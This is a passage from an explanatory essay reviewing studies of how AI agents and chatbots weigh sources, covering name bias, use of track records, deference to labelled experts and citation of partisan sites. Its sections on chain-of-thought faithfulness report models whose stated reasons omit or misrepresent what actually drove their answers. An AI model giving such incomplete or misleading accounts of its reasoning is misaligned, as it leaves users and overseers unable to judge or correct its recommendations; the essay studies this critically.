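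A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, rotating each list so that every result appeared once in every position. Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others, and the agents largely agreed on which. Ten of the twelve preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

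In another comparison, one of the two results was better because it met an extra requirement, and only cases where the agent selected exactly one result were counted. When the worse result came from a site the agent preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent typically chose the worse result 68% of the time. That figure fell to 2% when the better result came from the preferred site, and was 19% when the agent had no clear preference between the sites.

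These figures probably overstate the effect of names. Song and colleagues counted a site as preferred because the agent often chose its results, and those results may have had merits that the list of requirements missed, such as clearer descriptions. So they also swapped the site names of two results and left the titles and descriptions unchanged. All 12 agents chose a result more often under a preferred site's name, in all three domains, although a few of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

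The differences ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products and from 9 to 21 for scholarly papers, which are closer to the problem of weighing experts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, had a 14-point difference for papers, so the preferred name won about 57% of the time and the other 43%. That effect is real, but much smaller than 68% against 2%.

Song and colleagues also noticed that agents gave a reason for some of these choices. When a user had asked for a low price and the listings showed no prices, an agent would sometimes pick the preferred shop and write that it was usually cheap. To test whether such assumptions mattered, the researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings. If the agents had chosen the shop for its expected prices, the preference should have mostly disappeared.

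In one model, Tulu 3 8B, the preferred shop's share of choices fell from 88% to 59%, so assumptions about price probably influenced the model's choices. In Qwen3.5 27B, it fell only from 96% to 94%. If that model's explanation for a choice were that the shop was usually cheap, it would leave out most of what produced the choice.

### Instructions that worked and instructions that failed

Telling AI systems to ignore names has had mixed results. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news outlet, which did little and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist content. Song and colleagues told agents that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices, and the agents' choices hardly changed. But when Liao and Cao added one sentence telling a model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, the outlet's effect fell by 89%.

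The difference may be that Liao and Cao also told the model what to use instead. Some other results fit this explanation. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price when choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48%. But the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction directly. Still, the owner would probably do better to ask the assistant which report explains the pattern of the cracks than to tell it to forget who wrote the reports.

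A weaker preference isn't always better founded. As one remedy, Song and colleagues told agents that the less favoured shop usually sold things cheaply, which cut the favoured shop's share of choices by 7 to 23 percentage points. But the agents had no evidence for that claim either, so the instruction partly replaced one unsupported assumption with another.

### When a name is a good reason

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are desirable. A name can be a good reason to trust one of two identical texts more. Suppose that independent laboratories can reproduce 80% of the results in one journal and 50% of those in another. A reader who sees two papers with the same text, one from each journal, should trust the first more, because the journal's name is evidence of its track record, and the text doesn't show how carefully the researchers collected their data or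 how thoroughly anybody checked it.

If the reader later learns that an independent laboratory has reproduced both results, the names should matter much less, because the reader no longer needs reputation to predict whether they would hold up. Similarly, a shop's reputation for low prices should stop mattering once the customer can see the prices. Its reputation for delivering on time may still matter, so the preferences that remained when Song and colleagues supplied the prices weren't necessarily unreasonable.

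The record also has to concern the question at hand. NEJM's record is a reason to trust it on health, but a much weaker reason to trust it on computer vision. Liao and Cao think the preferences they found are mostly warranted, but they give an example of a local error. Their model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks them the other way round. A user who knew that the recommendation depended on the outlet could look up that ranking.

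A model can learn something like a track record. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products. In one version, the better product came from the same shop 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop for 70% to 75% of new pairs in which both products met the user's requirements equally well. When the better product came from each shop equally often during training, the models chose each shop about half the time.

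The researchers knew the record here because they had created it. Nobody can look up a comparable record for an outlet or an engineer mentioned in a commercial model's training text. The model may have learned how often Reid was right, or only how often people praised him. Either would often lead to the same recommendation, but only how often he was right would justify it.

### Whether the model mentions the name

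If an assistant relies on Reid's reputation, the owner would like it to say so. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of honesty in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as one attributing an answer to a professor. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, with all kinds of hint combined.

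Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. One hint said that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject favoured a particular answer, and it changed the models' answers to match in 34% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models' reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence on the answer in 54% of these cases. Across all kinds of hint, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 90% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale.

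A second method, which started by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", found that the models acknowledged the professor in 97% of the same cases. The two methods probably measured different things. A model that writes "the professor says B, and on reflection B fits the data best" mentions the professor but presents the data as its reason for choosing B. So the models seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor, but often not admitted how much he influenced their answers. The choice of method probably also explains some of the gap between Chen and colleagues' 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and Young's 75%, along with Young's more explicit hints and possible updates to the model.

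Some of the changed answers may also have been due to chance. A hint that only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list changed about 3% of answers to match, a rough estimate of how often models switch for no particular reason. That matters little for the professor hint, which changed 34% of answers. It matters more for the hint that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, which changed only 11% and was acknowledged least often, at 36%. Models may have left some of those changes unacknowledged because the hint didn't cause them.

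Most users read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words such as "professor" and "expert". When the professor had influenced the model, such a word appeared in both places in 59% of cases, only in the reasoning in 39%, and in neither in 2%. Someone who read only the answer would have found no sign of the professor about 41% of the time. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, did not mention a hint of any kind in any of its 819 influenced answers, though its reasoning did in 93% of cases. But the model was asked only to select an answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for reasons.

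In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two texts and briefly explain their choice, a task closer to weighing experts. The researchers labelled the texts as written by an expert, an ordinary human or a language model, then swapped the labels. The models tended to favour texts labelled as an expert's, but their explanations mentioned such labels between 0% and about 2% of the time.

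A low rate of disclosure isn't always evidence of dishonesty in this experiment, because the researchers counted all the explanations, including those where the label made no difference. One comparison of labels about who wrote the text shifted GPT-4o's choices by only 6 percentage points, so even a perfectly honest model might have mentioned the labels only about 6% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the labels giving a text's age. They shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 points towards those labelled as new, and it never mentioned them. Both models are old, and newer ones may disclose more.

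### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers are too quick to call reasoning that omits a hint unfaithful. Any explanation in words has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so an omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete. They found that hints could change a model's answer partly through the reasoning it wrote, even when that reasoning didn't mention the hint. For example, a professor's hint might lead a model to look for arguments for B, which might then help lead it to answer B.

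Zaman and Srivastava also let models try repeatedly. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. They take the improvement with more attempts as a sign of incompleteness. But if every attempt has the same chance p of mentioning the professor, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9 gives p ≈ 0.13. A user normally sees one attempt, which would leave out the professor about seven times out of eight.

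Their objection refutes the claim that an explanation is entirely false if it doesn't mention a hint, but it doesn't help the owner much. If an assistant gives three true observations about Reid's report but doesn't mention that it looked for them because he is famous, the explanation may be partly faithful, but the owner still lacks the fact that would have made him question the recommendation.

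*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions, without the planted hints used in these experiments. It finds that models trained to reason at length do better but still sometimes fail. Multiple-choice science questions may also be a relatively easy case. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), a study of three small models, hints changed answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, and choosing between two engineers seems closer to common sense.

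### What the owner loses

Suppose the assistant recommends Reid because he wrote a well-known textbook, but says his report explains the cracks better. The owner can check whether it does, but doesn't know to ask whether the textbook has anything to do with clay soils, or whether Reid has inspected a house since writing it.

The owner may also count the textbook twice. Suppose the textbook already made the owner think Reid twice as likely as Novak to be right (odds of 2:1, or 67%). If the owner then treats the assistant's recommendation as a separate reading of the reports, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 6:1, or 86%. But if the assistant was only responding to the same textbook, the odds should have stayed at 2:1.

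Asking a second assistant may not reveal the mistake. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly, possibly because they had learned from much of the same text. If both assistants favour Reid because he is famous, each may cite a different passage of his report, and the owner will think two careful readers independently reached the same conclusion.

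## When two sources' track records are exchanged

Studies that use real names can't easily separate a source's accuracy from its fame. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) avoids this problem because it uses invented sources and gives their track records in the prompt. The study tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios.

In one scenario, the question is whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at two o'clock. One source's report supports the upper cabinet and another's supports the lower. A trusted check of eight earlier reports from each source found that the first source was right seven times and the second four times. The researchers then exchange the two records and change nothing else.

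The swap effect is the resulting change in how often the model sides with the second source:

P(sides with second source | second has the better record) − P(sides with second source | first has the better record)

If a model sides with the second source in 30% of scenarios before the exchange and 80% after it, the swap effect is 50 percentage points. An effect of 100 means the model always followed the better record, and 0 means the records made no overall difference. The researchers used separate conversations to ask the model which source had been right more often, so that the question couldn't prompt it to use the record when choosing a side.

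| Model | Named the better source | Swap effect (points) | Effect of independence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |

The figures come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All six models could nearly always identify the source with the better record, but they ranged from ignoring the record to following it every time. In Learn2Discern, not knowing the outlets could partly explain why they had little effect on the models, but a lack of knowledge about the sources explains very little here. Qwen3.5-27B, an older model, had a swap effect of 0.7 points, and the effect was the same when counting only the scenarios where it had correctly identified the better source both times.

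The identification scores overstate how well some models understood the track records. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie in only 0.3% of scenarios. It could tell which of two records was better without understanding either one well. The Qwen models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, while the commercial models used their providers' default settings, which may explain some of the gap between them.

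### Independence and the limits of a forced choice

The last column of the table comes from a test in which two messages agree. In one version, each message reports a separate observation. In the other, both report the same one, like two engineers who relied on one soil survey. The figure is the difference between the two versions in how often the model accepts the answer the messages support.

GPT-5.4's choices depended heavily on whether the sources were independent and hardly at all on their records. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended mostly on the records, but this doesn't show that it disregarded independence. In the same test, the researchers also varied whether both sources had been right seven or only four times out of eight. This changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, which left room for an independence effect of at most 5.7 points.

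The model's behaviour may even have been reasonable. If a question has two possible answers, two sources that are each right half the time provide no evidence, even if they are independent. If the sources are good, one observation may be enough to decide the choice, and a second would only increase the model's confidence, which the test did not measure. In another test, two messengers reported either the same observation or two separate ones, and this difference shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.

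GPT-6 Sol did less well when a single messenger repeated a report. Repetition adds no evidence, but GPT-6 Sol chose the reported answer 23 points less often after it, and Claude Opus 4.7 chose that answer 17 points more often.

### What a good weighting would require

Zhang and colleagues marked neither answer in the swap test as correct, because the scenario doesn't settle where the binder is. The source with the better record can still be wrong this time. Eight reports are a small sample, and a source that guessed between two answers would get at least seven of the eight right about 3.5% of the time.

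The answer also depends on what else the model takes into account. Suppose it cautiously estimates from the two track records that one source is 80% accurate and the other 50%. Their reports then have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1. A model that starts at even odds should follow the better source, and should change sides when the track records are exchanged. But suppose it starts at 10:1 for the upper cabinet, because a trusted record showed the binder there that morning. Its odds for the upper cabinet should be 40:1 (98%) when the source favoring that cabinet has the better track record, and 10:4 (71%) when the other source does. It should choose the upper cabinet both times, so a swap effect of 0 can be reasonable. Its confidence should still fall from 98% to 71%, but a test that records only the model's choice cannot detect that change.

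A well-reasoned weighting must still treat like cases alike and ignore anything that doesn't bear on accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B fails this requirement. Changing the order of the paragraphs moved its choices 43.7 points towards whichever answer came later in the text, while exchanging the sources' track records moved them only 0.7 points. If it kept its answers after the exchange because the other evidence was overwhelming, reordering the paragraphs should not have changed them so much. Reordering moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.2 points.

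Most of the models answered correctly once the evidence was conclusive. When the researchers added a trusted record of where the binder was at two o'clock, all six models in the table were right at least 96% of the time. An assistant can therefore weigh disputed questions badly even if it answers settled ones very accurately.

### Telling a model how to weigh the evidence

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. They added text just before the final question but gave no new evidence. One version restated the relevant facts in prose. Another presented the same facts as a structured record arranged by source. A third added a general principle to that record, and a control used irrelevant text of about the same length. The table gives the swap effect in points for the two larger models, across all 500 scenarios.

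| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Structured record | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and principle | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the principle, the model was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether the reports were independent, and when the events happened. Repeated reports of the same evidence did not count as corroboration, and the model was not to decide by the order of the text alone. The principle contained no hint of either answer.

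Restating the facts helped, and arranging them neatly made little further difference. Adding the principle raised the swap effect by another 39.2 and 47.2 points. So both models could already use a track record, but mostly didn't until something in the prompt indicated that it mattered. A similar instruction had much less effect in Learn2Discern, perhaps because the models there had to recall the outlets' reputations themselves.

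These results could reflect obedience more than judgement, since the principle names past reliability first. Researchers could test this by adding a principle that names something irrelevant, such as which source writes longer sentences. If that changed the models' choices just as much, the models would be following instructions whether or not they were good. Zhang and colleagues tested the principle only together with the structured record, so it isn't clear how well it would work alone.

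The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, never had a swap effect above 0.6 points. The principle did raise its sensitivity to independence from 36.2 to 58.2 points in the test with two messengers. Newer models don't necessarily respond better. In a smaller experiment, adding the exact number of correct reports raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points but left Qwen3.8-27B's at 0.

### Stating a source's accuracy as a percentage

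A prompt can also give a track record as a single number. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They asked each question on its own, then again with a sentence saying that a source "correct 90% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option. Other versions put the source's accuracy at 20% or 50%, or described the source only as a subject expert. The table shows how often models switched from a correct first answer to the source's option.

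| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

As in Learn2Discern, giving up a correct answer can be reasonable. If the source's mistakes are independent of the model's and no wrong option is especially tempting, the model should switch when the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. These models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly without help, so they should often yield to a source that is right 90% of the time. Gemma's 58.6% may be more reasonable than GPT-5.4's 9.6%. The models were probably more confident than usual on the questions they got right, but Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure confidence.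 They too caution that deference is not always irrational.

This defence doesn't work for Qwen3-32B, which followed a source that is usually wrong about as often as one that is usually right. GPT-5.4 also nearly ignored the percentage, which fits its small swap effect. Some of its switches may have been due to chance, because the study doesn't report how often an irrelevant sentence moved a model to the same wrong option.

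All four models followed "a subject expert" more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%, even though the stated accuracy is a better reason to trust a source than the label alone. The size of the difference may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers tried only one wording of each claim and switched off extended reasoning. But telling an assistant that Reid is an expert may influence it more than reporting how often his diagnoses proved correct.

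### How far a record should carry

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far models extend a source's track record beyond the subject in which the source earned it. In a fictional village, Oren and Teo each forecast the river's level for twenty weeks. One is right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim was to be true when one of the two men endorsed it. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others gave a natural or spiritual cause for village events, such as attributing a recurring fever to conditions in the goat pens or to the spirits of the burial ground.

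All six models used the record to judge new river forecasts, rating them 15 to 41 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them. In five models, his endorsement was also worth 18 to 30 points more than his rival's on natural causes, but at most 6 points more on spiritual ones. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely used the record for anything except river forecasts.

Guan concentrates on the boundary between natural and spiritual claims, but for someone choosing between experts, it is more worrying how easily the river-forecasting record carried over to fevers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 gave the better forecaster about as much extra credit on the natural causes of fevers as on the river itself (20 points against 19, and 30 against 29). A good river forecaster may be a careful observer in general, but that would justify only a little extra trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious, giving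 him 23 extra points on fevers and 38 on the river. DeepSeek V3 also rated real religious claims, such as those about God and the afterlife, 31.5 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them.

The effect on spiritual claims may have been small because the models rated these claims between 0 and 7 before anyone endorsed them, so an endorsement from the weaker forecaster could hardly lower the ratings. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village that believes in spirits, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of the five models but disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

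The better forecaster's account of his method also mattered. His advantage on natural causes was 5 to 18 points smaller when he said a river spirit told him the level than when he said he read a measuring post, though his forecasts were equally accurate in both cases. It is reasonable to consider how a source gets things right when deciding how far to trust it on other subjects. But a measuring post doesn't help explain a fever, so the models may still have trusted him too much when he said he used one.

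Both studies tested Qwen3.5-27B. Exchanging two records moved its choices by less than one point in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, but in Guan's village the better record raised its rating of a river forecast by 41 points. Guan asked it to rate one person's claim at a time and let it reason briefly first, while Zhang and colleagues made it choose between two conflicting reports without explanation. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, but a model can evidently show a swap effect near zero in one setting and still use a track record in another.

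### Training a model to use the record

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can correct the problem. A model saw how other models, called peers, had answered five earlier questions. It then saw the peers' answers to a new question and had to answer it itself. The first experiments used two peers, one always right and the other always wrong.

Zhou and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward, in this case a correct final answer. This improved accuracy in most cases, but the models learned little about using the peers' track records. The researchers tested this by reversing the peers' roles on the new question, so that the previously reliable peer gave a wrong answer. A model that relied on the track records should then have done very badly. Yet Qwen 2.5-3B,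 when it could read the peers' reasoning, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% accuracy on mathematics problems. It had mostly learned to judge the answers themselves, which earned the same reward.

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps. In the first, the model receives only the peers' earlier answers and selects the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it receives its own selection, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not their earlier ones. Training rewards the model for selecting the right peer in the first step and for answering correctly in the second. When Qwen 2.5-3B received the peers' answers without their reasoning, its accuracy with this method was 81.1% in mathematics and 89.2% in coding, compared with 73.0% and 75.7% with ordinary training.

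Separating the steps was essential. When the researchers rewarded the model for naming the right peer but let it see everything at once, accuracy fell to 62.2% in mathematics and 55.4% in coding. The model guessed the reliable peer from the new answers because this was easier than studying the old ones.

Larger models benefited from the two steps without any extra training. In one test where three of four peers gave plausible wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% when it had no record of the peers and 97.8% when it first named the peer it trusted. The test had only 90 questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little, but this 13.4-point difference is large.

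Training therefore seems able to reduce models' neglect of track records, and in some models a better prompt is enough. GPT-6 Sol, a commercial model, can follow a record consistently. But rewarding correct answers did not reliably teach Zhou and colleagues' small models to use the record, and a newer model may still fail to use it, as Qwen3.8-27B does. Zhou and colleagues had to reward use of the record directly, which they could do only because they knew which peer was reliable. Cooke's weights likewise depend on questions whose answers the tester already knows.

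A model that learns to trust sources with good records will also make mistakes when those sources do. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' roles, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 66.7%, below the 84.4% it had achieved without any record. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell less, from 87.8% to 78.9%, but it had also gained less from the record. Some loss is unavoidable, because anyone who sensibly trusts a source that has always been right will be misled the first time it is wrong.

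Finally, the model has to work out each source's track record correctly. Zhou and colleagues' prompts showed each peer's answers but not which were right, so the model had to mark them itself. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash named the reliable peer 92.5% of the time. The much smaller Qwen 3-4B managed 52.5% even after training, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen was in much the same position as Goldman's novice. An assistant comparing Reid and Novak would also have to judge their past work itself if it had their old reports but no record of what the builders later found.

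## Chatbots that cite sources without saying who is behind them

Public chatbots search for their own sources, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models had only the peers they were given. Auditors can see a chatbot's answer and its links, but not how much each page influenced the answer.

A citation can be inadequate in several ways. Suppose an assistant tells the homeowner to underpin the house and cites a page. The link may be dead or lead to the wrong page. The page may discuss cracks without recommending underpinning. It may recommend underpinning but belong to a firm that sells it. Or the page may be excellent, but the assistant gives no reason to follow it over pages that advise waiting. A developer could solve any one of these problems without solving the other three.

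Several well-known audits combine poor sourcing with other faults in a single score. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini on questions about the news. Across 18 countries and 14 languages, 45% of the answers had a "significant issue", meaning anything that could materially mislead the user. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Neither figure shows how often a chatbot relied on a poor source.

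### Dead links and unsupported claims

A wrong link is the easiest of these failures to catch, because the reader only has to click on it. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* adds that chatbots invent links and often cite republished copies of an article instead of the original. Several links may therefore lead to the same report.

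It takes longer to discover that a real page does not support the claim attached to it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis split about 7,500 of the summaries that Google places above its search results into single factual claims, and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. About one claim in nine (11.03%) failed the check. Of all the claims, 6.98% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.66% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.39% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed. Since the 2.66% amounted to 2,609 claims, there were about 98,000 claims in total, or 13 per summary, and an average summary contained one or two that failed.

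The true rate may be lower because the researchers' software did not read user-written pages, such as forum posts. If those pages supported every failed claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Google replied that summaries sometimes draw on multiple pages. That could explain a claim that combines facts from two pages, but not one that a cited page contradicts.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's summaries on medical questions, describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary told her to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. The advice may have been good, but she could not have found out who gave it or why. The researchers could check only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements in the summaries against a cited page. The rest had no citation or cited pages that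 were not fully readable.

The roughly 1,400 claims in the Washington University study on which cited pages disagreed are the closest to the dispute between Reid and Novak. In each case, a summary made a claim that one of its own sources disputed, so a reader who checked only the page that agreed would have thought the matter settled.

### Partisan sites presented as local news

A page can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. Political groups in the United States run websites, which journalists call "pink slime", that look like independent local newspapers but don't tell readers who pays for them. On 25 September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit in Politico of how often seven chatbots cited such sites in answers about the midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results.

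| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |
| All 168 answers | 48.2% |

The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 answers and Grok in 7. That difference is probably real, but Claude and Gemini were only two answers apart. Overall, 81 answers cited a partisan site, and one identified the site as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text, though more links sometimes followed.

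NewsGuard based its questions on recent stories from twelve of the partisan sites, six leaning left and six leaning right, according to *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增* from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). The audit therefore measured what happens when a partisan site has already covered the subject, and its figures don't mean that half of all chatbot answers about American elections rely on such sites. The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more during the period. A network may therefore be able to gain citations simply by publishing more.

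People also disagree about which sites deserve the label. When NewsGuard counted such sites in 2024, the journalism professor Dan Kennedy objected that it was stretching the definition. He told TechNewsWorld, in *‘Pink Slime’ Sites Outnumber Daily Newspapers on the Web*, that States Newsroom, one of the networks on the list, should perhaps be more transparent but still produced valuable work. Kennedy's point is good, because partisan funding doesn't make a report false. But readers who don't know about the funding can't take it into account.

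In at least one case, the publishers' names were available. The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator both cover the state's Senate race. On 7 August the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local outlet, reported that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, was behind The Alaska Navigator. After that date, a chatbot that searched for the publishers' names could have found them. By contrast, nobody had written down the physicists' opinion of Clapham's paper.

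In response to the audit, Microsoft said that Copilot answers from high-quality search results and that users should review the sources. Readers who do so can see when a page doesn't contain the claim it is cited for, but reviewing helps much less when a site hides its owner, because the link leads to what looks like a local newspaper.

### What ChatGPT could have said about the Kalamazoo Beacon

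The public radio network NPR documented a similar case in more detail. Less than two weeks before the election, it asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon.

NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that the Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The digital security firm VisionHeight linked it to 36 other sites. All 37 were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. Ten posed as local news outlets, and for a time their descriptions promised community stories "once a content-sourcing workflow exists". NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The House Democrats' campaign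 committee denied involvement, and McCann did not respond.

ChatGPT may have been right that McCann's plan was the most detailed, but a site that writes about only one candidate can't support that comparison. This would have justified discounting the Beacon, and a voter could have checked it by looking through the 16 stories, without finding out who owns the site. An outlet that exists to promote McCann would praise his plan whether or not another candidate's was more detailed, so its praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

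The Beacon could still have been useful in another way. Articles in the network link to voting records and news reports, so ChatGPT could have told the voter that the site gives a favourable account of McCann's positions and cited the records themselves.

The other 36 sites create a problem because they aren't independent. Each of the ten candidates promoted by a supposed local outlet also had a site of opinion articles, and appeared again on the network's state and national sites. A chatbot that found McCann praised on several of these sites might mistake this for agreement among independent sources. Schuster and colleagues' experiments with repeated tables give some reason to expect that mistake.

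The network's operator had also made the sites easy for chatbots to use. All of them explicitly allowed AI companies' software to collect their text, many articles were written as questions and answers, and each site had a plain-text list of its articles. Many news organisations block the same software because it takes their work without bringing in revenue. A chatbot may therefore be able to read the Beacon but not the newspaper that would have contradicted it, and so be unable to compare the two.

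NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about the candidates. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and in 17 of those it cited a site posing as local news. When NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites every time. Gemini never cited the network, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites were also missing from the first page of Google's ordinary search results, so Gemini's result may be due more to the search engine than to the model. NPR asked each question only once, and another attempt might have produced different links.

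### Good sources and correct answers

A chatbot with better sources doesn't necessarily give more accurate answers. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, has been testing seven AI products on voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. ChatGPT was the most accurate of the three, but it had cited partisan sites more often than the other two in NewsGuard's audit.

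The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. Anthropic also objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its interface for programmers, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said that the web version gave comparable results. Still, one of the questions concerned the same Michigan district, and Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by post that were later than the real ones. A voter who followed them could have missed the chance to register, whatever sources Claude had cited.

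Forum AI reported that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The citations may not have caused the errors, since a long answer has more room for both citations and errors.

### Why chatbots did better against foreign propaganda

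NPR and NewsGuard got a more encouraging result, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July they asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

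On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. A debunk had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it or its sourcing accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR also compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge a story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but those on Microsoft's Bing did not.

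This was a lenient test for search engines, because one good link among several bad ones was enough to pass. The chatbots' better result is therefore fairly impressive, although Google objected that the questions were rare and not typical of normal use.

The result looks less surprising next to NewsGuard's other work. In May, NewsGuard (2026) called it alarming that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when prompted on controversial news. The chatbots in NPR's test failed to debunk about a quarter of the stories, but that quarter includes muddled answers, so the two measures aren't the same. Still, much of the difference in tone comes from comparing chatbots with search engines instead of with a perfect record.

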